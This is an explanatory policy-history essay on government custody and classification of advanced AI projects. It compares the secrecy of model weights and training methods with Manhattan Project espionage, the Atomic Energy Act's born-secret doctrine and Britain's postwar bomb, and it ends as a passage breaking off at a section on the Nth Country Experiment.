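# Military and State Custody of Advanced AI Projects, and What Happens When Their Secrets Leak or Are Rebuilt

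## What state custody of an AI project means and what there is to keep secret

State custody of an artificial intelligence (AI) project means that a government or its armed forces control who may see, run, copy or change an AI system or the research behind it, whether or not the government owns the system. The United States and China both moved toward such control in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the newest models from the US company Anthropic (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). In October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and told exporters to register any transfer of them in the meantime (law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

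What a state can keep secret, and for how long, depends partly on the form of custody and partly on the kind of secret. Protecting a file that only a data centre can run is a different problem from protecting an idea that an engineer can remember.

### Forms of custody

In the loosest form of state custody, the company keeps its model and officials review it before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), a US executive order of June 2026 lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but gives the agencies no power to approve or block a launch. Practice may be stricter than the text. Later that month, one developer released new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement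 in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had still not published.

An export restriction also leaves the project with its owner, but the state decides who else may receive it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. (US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".) Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

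A model is not a physical item like an ingot of metal, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out, so it is not obvious what counts as exporting one. The two governments define it differently. In its letter, the US government treated access to a model as an export, a claim that Mondaq calls novel. China's draft does not restrict ordinary use, so a foreign customer may send questions to a restricted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another over a network. Installing the model on servers abroad would need a licence, according to Akin.

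Hosting gives the state more control. A company installs a copy of its model on a military network, and the armed forces decide who logs in and what they ask. The company still owns the model, but it may see little of how soldiers and analysts use it. In contract research, the state pays a company, university or laboratory for specified work, and the contract settles who owns the results, who may publish them and which staff need security clearances.

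US policy has been pushing agencies and AI companies closer together. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models (the most advanced ones) and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The assistance listed in the memorandum includes help with vetting company staff.

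The tightest form of state custody is a project that the state owns and runs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a US version in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates an internationally agreed halt instead. They list the national project's advantages as a central ability to impose safeguards and limited spread of dangerous capabilities, and its disadvantages as an arms race and a high risk of losing control of the AI.

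These measures are ordered by how much of a project passes into state hands. The order is a poor guide to how restrictive each measure is. The June export letter led to the shutdown of two models worldwide, while a model on a military network keeps running for the users the armed forces admit.

### The secrets in an AI project

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. An algorithmic secret is a method or finding that makes training cheaper or a model better. It can be expressed in words or code. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by doing the work, which documents do not fully convey.

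According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), China's draft technology export catalogue would restrict "core technologies" that cover weights, key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training models better and running them faster. The firm warns companies that handing over just one of these may count as an export even if the whole model stays in China. A secret project has more to protect, because its plans, test results, staff expertise and existence can matter as much as its code.

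| Secret | Where it is stored | How it can be copied | After a copy is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Large files on the servers that train or run the model | Network transfer, or a drive carried out of the building | No reliable recall; the new holder can run and alter the model offline |
| Algorithmic secrets | Source code, internal papers, the memory of staff | Download, photograph, conversation, a change of employer | No recall; a court can forbid use, but people still know the method |
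| Training data | Bulk storage, with some fragments inside the weights | Bulk transfer, or extraction of fragments from the model | No reliable recall; the owner can only stop further copying |
| Test results | Reports, logs and sets of test questions | Documents, or a repeat of the test by anyone with access to the model | No recall; the results lose value as newer models replace the one tested |
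| Plans | Memos, budgets, contracts for buildings and power | Documents, talk, inference from large purchases | No recall, but the project can change its plans |
| Tacit knowledge | The people and teams who do the work | Hiring, training and working side by side | No recall; the skill goes where the person goes |
| The project's existence | Everyone involved, plus budgets and sites | One sentence, or inference from staff and spending | No recall; denial may still create doubt |

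Some numbers illustrate the gap between the first two rows. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, which would take about nine hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second line. To run the model, a thief would then need at least 20 specialised chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. A guard can therefore watch for a very large transfer, and a thief without the hardware can't use what was stolen.

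A one-page training recipe might give the mix of data at each stage, how fast the model's weights should change, and one trick that stops the training run from failing. A page of three thousand characters takes up about three kilobytes, roughly a billionth of the size of the weights file. An engineer can memorize the page, and a search at the door would not detect it.

Using a stolen recipe takes more computing power than using stolen weights, because the model still has to be trained. One of the thresholds in China's draft is 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 290 days to reach it. Stolen weights therefore give a thief of modest means one finished model, while a stolen recipe lets a rival that already owns a large cluster train every later model with fewer resources. Barnett and Scher list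 the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems, and this example shows why the two need different protections.

A developer can withdraw access to a model, but it is almost impossible to recall copies of it. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 quickly because customers used them on servers it controlled. It could not have switched off a copy on someone else's machine. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that the theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond to an emergency, and calls for protections to be in place before anyone builds such a model.

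Publishing a model's weights is just as irreversible. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that hackers value open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they can run them locally and change their settings. It also reports that the Chinese company Alibaba unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. Withholding them protects the new edition but not the earlier Qwen models, which many people have already downloaded.

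Training data and test results are less obvious secrets. Under China's draft, a model can fall under control because of the data it was trained on. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe a company that trains a model at home on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety, and then delivers only the weights to a customer abroad. The delivery may still need a licence, even though the data never leave the country. The draft exempts cases where such data make up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the company meets further conditions, including that the model's output does not reproduce the data. The rule makes technical sense to the extent that models memorise parts of their training data.

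Testing an AI model can create new secrets. To check whether an unreleased model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a company has to ask it for that help. If the answer is good, the tester may have just received controlled information, as Homeland Security Newswire points out. The tester's nationality and clearance then matter for security.

### Classification, clearances and secure networks

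US classification rests mainly on Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Information is Confidential if officials expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Officials who classify information also set a date or event for its release. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies.

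Officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that it or someone working for it has produced. If a company trains a model with its own money, the weights are a trade secret, and officials cannot classify them just because they are dangerous. The state has to control them by other means, such as export law or a contract. Work that a company does for the government under contract can be classified from the start. A separate law with a wider reach covers nuclear weapons information.

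A clearance is an official decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive information up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that their assigned task requires it. Managers compartmentalise a project when they apply that test strictly and divide the work so that each person sees only one part. This works fairly well for model weights, since few people need to copy the whole file, but badly for algorithmic secrets, because the researchers who improve a training method have to understand it.

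A small number of senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, can create a special access programme when they judge the normal rules for a classification level too weak for a particular secret. Each programme has its own list of people allowed access, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not put anyone on it. The government admits that some of these programmes exist but keeps the existence of others, called unacknowledged programmes, secret.

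Physical barriers support the rules about people. Staff read and discuss the most sensitive material in rooms with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping, and they leave their phones outside. Classified networks run separately from the public internet. The US military uses one network for material up to Secret and another for Top Secret intelligence. Files moving between a classified network and an ordinary one must pass through a controlled transfer point, which makes it harder to carry off several terabytes unnoticed. These barriers don't stop people from leaving with what they remember.

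### Leak and replication

A project can lose exclusive hold of a secret in two ways. The secret can leak through theft, disclosure, staff departures or accident, or outsiders can replicate the project's result, with or without the help of leaks.

The US system of clearances and closed rooms is designed to stop leaks, in which a file, document or person crosses the project's boundary. Even a perfectly sealed project can't prevent independent replication, in which a team elsewhere reads the published research, buys its own chips and works out the same method by trial and error. To slow such a team, a state has to restrict the team's access to what it needs, above all chips, or persuade researchers outside the project to publish less.

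It is hard to tell from a distance whether a secret has leaked or been rebuilt. Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap with US industry leaders in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times. That progress could have come from theft, hiring, training on the outputs of US models, independent research, or some mixture of these. A government that blames theft will tighten security, but if the cause was independent research, the money it spends on security won't slow its rival.

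Replication also affects how long a secret lasts, and China's draft export controls partly allow for this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that the proposed controls exclude AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. On a plain reading, a foreign laboratory's paper could end the control on the same method in China. One of the draft's tests for restricting a model is whether it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export, so a model can stop meeting that test when enough rivals overtake it. The tests of training compute and parameter count don't depend on rivals' progress. Unless the final rules change them, a Chinese model could still need an export licence long after outsiders had built its equal.

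## The Manhattan Project, its spies and the law that made bomb knowledge secret from birth

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it and the government owned nearly everything in it, so it is the clearest historical case of the tightest form of state custody. The project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which in August 1949 tested a bomb of almost the same design as the American one. Between the war and that test, Congress passed a law that treats knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Some writers on AI policy now see that law as a model for classifying AI research.

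### How the Army held the project

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed the project, spread the work over distant sites. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. All workers, including scientists and builders, signed a pledge of silence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Groves also compartmentalised the project, so most workers knew their own task but little about the project's purpose. He regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical components, according to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995).

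Los Alamos was supposed to be the Manhattan Project's most secure site. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves planned to put its scientists in uniform but backed down when many of the people he needed objected. The site still became an Army post. A fence nine and a half feet high, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, travelled with a bodyguard under the name James Oberhelm.

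Rules were looser inside Los Alamos because Oppenheimer insisted that scientists be able to talk freely to each other, and in return he accepted tight controls on their contact with the outside world. By June 1943, anyone who could work more effectively with a document could read it. No rule governed conversation, though staff were told to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that speakers discussed too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, although Los Alamos needed that information for its work.

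Most of the protection was at the outer fence. Once inside, a scientist could learn a great deal about the bomb, and two of the Soviet Union's sources were scientists.

### The leaks the Army found and the spies it missed

Army investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks of project information to unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes these figures from the project's official history. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage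 Act.

The tally of 100 suspected espionage cases covers only what investigators noticed. In *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) reports, from a page of the history that the government had withheld by mistake, that quick action was believed to have kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies. He dates the history to 1944. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) dates the security report to December 1945 and describes the 100 suspected cases as confirmed.

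The belief had some basis. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), officials did catch Soviet contacts at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and they dismissed suspects or drafted them into the Army to get them away from sensitive work. But they missed at least three spies at Los Alamos:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission and worked in the Theoretical Division. He had been passing British atomic research to Soviet intelligence since late 1941, and from Los Alamos he passed detailed information on weapon design.
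- Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate of 18 and the laboratory's youngest scientist, approached the Soviets in late 1944. He gave them a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of the implosion bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. (In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction can run through it.) His material was thinner than Fuchs's but served to confirm it.
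- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, worked on parts for the implosion bomb. His wife carried information to his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence. Greenglass later testified that he had also drawn sketches of a mould for the explosive charges.

None of the three knew about the other two. Most of the project's spies volunteered, out of ideology rather than for money. Compartmentalisation limits what a person can see, but each of these men passed on information from his own job. The public learned of a fourth Los Alamos spy, the Army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, when declassified material revealed his part (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*).

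Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after US codebreakers had read Soviet intelligence cables in a programme called Venona. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and four days after he signed his statement, President Harry Truman ordered work on that weapon to continue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). According to the Bulletin, the case may have influenced that order and did influence a second one. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but the government never charged him because he admitted nothing and it would not expose Venona in open court.

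Secrecy gave the Soviet Union a clue. In April 1942 a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and he correctly inferred that secret work on a bomb was under way. Withholding papers probably also hurt Germany's program. Leo Szilard and other physicists had begun to do so in 1940, before the Army was involved. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got a wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes this episode from a history of US classification. It is some of the better evidence that withholding a single finding can lead a rival to choose the wrong approach, although the German measurement error was also necessary.

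### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. Nobody disputes that espionage helped, but estimates of the time it saved range from months to about two years.

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. According to the Department of Energy's history, all the espionage together probably saved the Soviets "at least 12-18 months". The Federation of American Scientists cites unattributed estimates of about two years. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed several of the Soviet bomb's makers, believes that stolen secrets saved "months or even years", according to a 1995 summary by Carnegie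 Corporation of New York. By Dean's estimate, the Soviet test would have taken place between August 1950 and August 1951 without Fuchs.

The historian John Earl Haynes makes a larger claim in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*. He agrees that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, but says that knowing which approaches had failed let it do so with a fraction of the time, money and manpower. His point about failed approaches is convincing, but the claim about manpower is harder to accept. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway cites official Soviet figures of over 600,000 people on the project in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 at its peak. The Soviet figures date from two years after the first Soviet test, but they still suggest an enormous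 effort.

The estimates depend on what else was holding the Soviet project back. A stolen design saved a lot of time if design was the slowest part, but less if the project had to wait for uranium anyway. Holloway gives much weight to uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get enough, and it found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. A Soviet team had earlier found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That stockpile may therefore have saved about as much time as all the spies did, by the low estimates.

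The Soviet Union also had physicists who could use what the spies sent. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material, but the German invasion prevented their paper from being published. They built on a method that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in an open journal. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without intelligence, though more slowly.

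Stolen information did not help until someone trusted it and had the means to act on it. Britain's 1941 report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow that October, but officials did nothing with it. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, suspected a trap. As late as May 1945, the Soviet project's leaders asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that the weapon worked, which even perfect security at Los Alamos could not have hidden.

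### Knowledge that is secret from birth

After the war the government had to decide how much to keep secret. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, an official account of the project went on sale. It left out anything its reviewers thought was important to making bombs, unless they thought it was already known or easy to work out. Many scientists wanted the wartime controls to end altogether.

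Congress was at first inclined to agree, and the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 began as a fairly liberal measure on research. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke that a Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, had defected in Canada with evidence of spying. Groves then told senators in a closed session that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed on information about the project. The more conservative members toughened the bill, changing its section on "Dissemination of Information" to one on "Control of Information". The finished Act moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret unless the government releases it.

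Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, so the Act loosened some earlier controls by letting companies receive Restricted Data and making it easier to declassify. Officials could now release information if releasing it posed no "undue risk" to national security.

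A new idea can become Restricted Data without an official's decision or any government stake in the work, unlike ordinary classified information. If a university physicist works out a better bomb design with pencil and paper, the design is Restricted Data from that moment, even if the physicist has never held a clearance or a government contract. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It is also exempt from automatic declassification after 25 years.

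Passing on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to help a foreign nation, is a serious crime. A lesser offence requires only reason to believe the data will be used that way. Prosecutors have rarely tested these provisions, partly because a trial can spread the secret further. Mark and Scher cite the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors charged him with espionage, not with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

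The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a narrower law, covers other private inventions. It lets the Patent Office withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep silent when a defence agency advises that disclosure would harm national security. An order normally lasts a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. The Act can apply to work the government neither funded nor owns, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office therefore would not review a training method that an AI company kept as a trade secret or published without applying for a patent.

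### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has directly considered the born-secret doctrine. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had no access to classified files and worked from public sources. When a congressman sent the Department of Energy a list of questions on his behalf, the department classified the questions. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works.

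The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found the information. Judge Robert Warren held some of the hearings in secret. Morland and the editors could not attend those because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances but then could not tell their clients what they had heard.

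In March 1979 Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. Such an order is a "prior restraint", which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren thought publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb met that test, because a nuclear war could kill everyone, which would also end their right to free speech.

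The magazine appealed, but in September 1979, before a higher court ruled, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case as moot, and *The Progressive* published its article. The order had delayed one article for about six months, while the case drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have. The doctrine is still law, and no appeals court has upheld it or struck it down.

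### The case for classifying AI research

Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the Atomic Energy Act as their model for classifying AI research. Scher also wrote about a US national project. Their paper examines whether such a law would survive in court. They call classification sound policy but do not say it should take priority over other measures. The case for classification rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

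One premise is that the research is dangerous, as well as the finished models. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. If a government controlled only finished models, a rival or a terrorist group could still read how to build one. This is plausible, since a short training recipe can save a well-equipped rival much work. But the physics of the bomb was already public by 1940, and most countries were held back by a lack of uranium and factories. They concede that AI has lower physical barriers than nuclear weapons, and that these barriers may fall further as training needs less computing power. Lower barriers make a secret method more valuable to outsiders, but also easier for them to discover independently.

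The argument also assumes that nuclear secrecy worked. Mark and Scher note that countries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, that nine states have them, and that nobody has credibly reported a terrorist group with one. They add that secrecy's contribution "may be indirect", and they are right to be cautious. The Soviet Union tested a bomb just over four years after the first American test, and Britain, whose scientists had worked on the project, later built its own. Control of uranium and plutonium explains at least as much of the weapons' slow spread as secrecy does, so the record only weakly supports classifying AI research.

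Another premise is that officials can say which research is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Act ties secrecy to weapons, special nuclear material and nuclear energy. AI has no equally clear boundary. A method that makes training 20 per cent cheaper helps both a translation company and a military hacking unit. A broad definition would classify much ordinary computer science, while a narrow one would miss the next important discovery. Updating the definition would also be slow. Mark and Scher describe a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, with reviews of up to 90 days both before and after it. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. A born-secret law would avoid the delay for individual discoveries, but researchers would have to guess whether their results were legal to share.

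Congress would also have to authorise the scheme, because no US agency now has a general power to classify private AI research. Mark and Scher argue that agencies can't find this power in old laws, since recent Supreme Court decisions have led courts to expect clear authorisation from Congress on questions of great economic or political importance. They doubt that the Defense Production Act could fill the gap, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to stop people from publishing. This is more a practical obstacle than an objection in principle, since Congress passed such a law for nuclear data in 1946 and could pass one for AI.

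The most serious legal objection is free speech. An order not to publish a research paper would be a prior restraint like the one against *The Progressive*. In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that a court might find the danger from AI too speculative, because nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb does. They reply that a law could require hard evidence of grave danger before officials block a particular paper. Such a law would have a better chance in court, but it would leave most AI research open until the danger was clear, giving up much of the advantage of making information secret from birth.

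Court decisions on computer code add to the difficulty. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* a federal district court ruled that the program's source code, the version people write and read, was speech, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. An appeals panel largely agreed in 1999 but declined to treat all software as expression. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a final ruling on the question.

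Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not model weights, which people cannot read and which work as instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government has more legal power to restrict weights, which are already easier to keep secret, than algorithms, which it would most need to classify.

Courts have been more willing to accept rules on what software does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use that case to defend licences for releasing AI models. The case is weaker support for a law that bans research papers, because Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the stricter Pentagon Papers test to such a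 law.

Even a valid law would be hard to enforce. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, leaked secret documents in Discord chat groups, although he had a security clearance and a legal duty to protect them. AI research can spread the same way, and anyone who receives it can start experimenting at once on a personal computer. The Manhattan Project could at least search the mail leaving Los Alamos, but a law covering every AI researcher in the country would apply to people who don't all work at a guarded site where their messages could be checked.

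### When a model works out a secret from public texts

AI may also produce information that nuclear law already treats as secret. Suppose someone asks a commercial model, trained only on public books, papers and declassified reports, how part of a hydrogen bomb works. The model combines hints from many of these sources, fills the gaps with ordinary physics, and gives an answer that matches something the government still protects. Nobody has stolen anything, and no single source contained the secret. Morland did much the same in 1978 without AI.

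On a plain reading of the 1954 Act, that answer is Restricted Data, because the definition covers all data on weapon design and makes no exception for conclusions drawn from public sources. The user now has a nuclear secret on a home computer, and the company may have another copy in its logs. Still, a user who asked out of curiosity and tells nobody has probably not committed the crime of passing it on.

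The company may have no way to tell that this has happened. AI models sometimes give confident answers that are wrong, so this one could be too, and checking it requires classified knowledge. An official who tells an uncleared engineer that part of the answer is right has revealed the secret, so AI companies need help from people with clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with AI companies, including Anthropic, to test models for nuclear dangers and to develop filters for worrying conversations. Cleared experts can judge a model's answers and give the company a list of warning signs that doesn't reveal a secret.

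A filter makes the answer harder to extract, but it doesn't settle whether the model itself is Restricted Data. If the weights hold a protected passage almost word for word, they arguably contain the secret. If the model instead derives the answer each time, calling the weights secret would be like classifying a physicist because she knows enough to design a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act restricts what she may tell others, but it doesn't classify her. Treating every sufficiently capable model as Restricted Data could put much of the AI industry under nuclear secrecy rules, including models never intended for weapons work.

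Mark and Scher think courts will probably treat text a person produces with an AI model as that person's speech, but they doubt that weights have the same protection. The government might therefore find it easier to restrict a model than to stop someone from publishing its answer, although it would have a stronger argument about danger with a real bomb design than with most AI research. It could also ask the company to block similar questions. If thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, the government would be in the same position as in September 1979, when the information was in print elsewhere and an order against one publisher could no longer contain it.

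## Bombs and ciphers rebuilt outside the secret project

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 shut Britain out of American nuclear work. The two countries had merged their projects in 1943, and a British mission of more than twenty people had helped build the first bombs at Los Alamos. After the Act, British scientists still in the United States could no longer see papers they had written days earlier. Britain still built its own bomb, which shows how much a project's former staff can rebuild without its files.

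Some outsiders rebuilt secret work without experience from the original project. In the 1960s, three young American physicists designed a nuclear weapon from published literature. In the 1970s, American academics discovered public-key encryption, which British intelligence had already found and kept secret. Rebuilding ideas took far fewer resources than rebuilding skills and materials, though not always less time.

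### Britain's bomb

A committee of British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and officials gave the programme the cover name High Explosive Research. They chose William Penney to lead the design but did not tell him until May. Penney was a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

Under an agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how former members of the British mission helped to write a working manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain copy the Nagasaki bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Klaus Fuchs was especially useful because his spying for the Soviet Union had left him with an outstanding memory of the American work and because, unlike his colleagues, he had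 taken papers out of the laboratory. His spying therefore contributed to the British bomb as well as the Soviet one.

The team could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but it knew much less about how to make them. Its members had worked in many but not all parts of Los Alamos. They knew a few tricks for handling plutonium but little about its metallurgy, and none of them could make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They also had to learn how to produce and handle polonium, a highly radioactive metal used to start the chain reaction. The detailed results of many experiments had stayed in America, so the team had to repeat those experiments.

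The British ran into problems even where they felt sure of their knowledge. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the staff resorted to filling the gaps with adhesive tape. Trial firings did not reassure them that the remaining flaws were small enough until the summer of 1952, a few months before the test.

The British design also stopped being a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans had assembled that bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a plane to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish assembly in flight. They then worried that a chain reaction might start while the crew was assembling it. Penney reluctantly altered the central part of the design in September 1950, and his team altered it again in mid-1951.

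In 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Penney had to compete with other government departments for skilled people, some of whom were also wanted for the guided missile programme.

Making plutonium was at least as hard as designing the bomb. Britain had to build a uranium plant, two large reactors at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. The 1946 Act made this harder too, because the United States would not supply helium for a weapons programme. This was one reason the British cooled their reactors with air. The reactors produced less plutonium than planned, and Penney received his first shipment from Windscale only in June 1952.

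Between 1946 and 1953 the organisation that built the production plants spent £72 million, and the research establishment at Harwell spent almost £27 million. The weapons establishment spent a little over £9.5 million, about 9 per cent of the total. A complete set of American bomb drawings would have reduced only the smallest of these costs. It probably wouldn't have brought the test forward much either, because Penney couldn't build a core until he had the plutonium.

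Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after ministers decided to build it. The bomb was aboard HMS *Plym*, a frigate anchored off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia. MacKenzie estimates that the original American project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. He warns against reading too much into such figures, because Britain had less money and gave the work a lower priority, and nobody can separate the time spent on design from the time spent waiting for material. Still, Britain took longer than the Manhattan Project even though people who had helped build the American bomb worked on the British one.

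The Act delayed Britain's bomb programme but did not stop it. In 1949 the Americans offered to make bombs available to Britain if it gave up its own programme. The British refused because they thought a great power should not depend on others for such a weapon, and they proposed a full exchange of information instead. Some senior Americans opposed this, and Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 helped end the talks. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the next year Congress amended the Act so the two countries could work together again.

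### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. American analysts called the next country to get the bomb the "Nth country". The following spring the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets.

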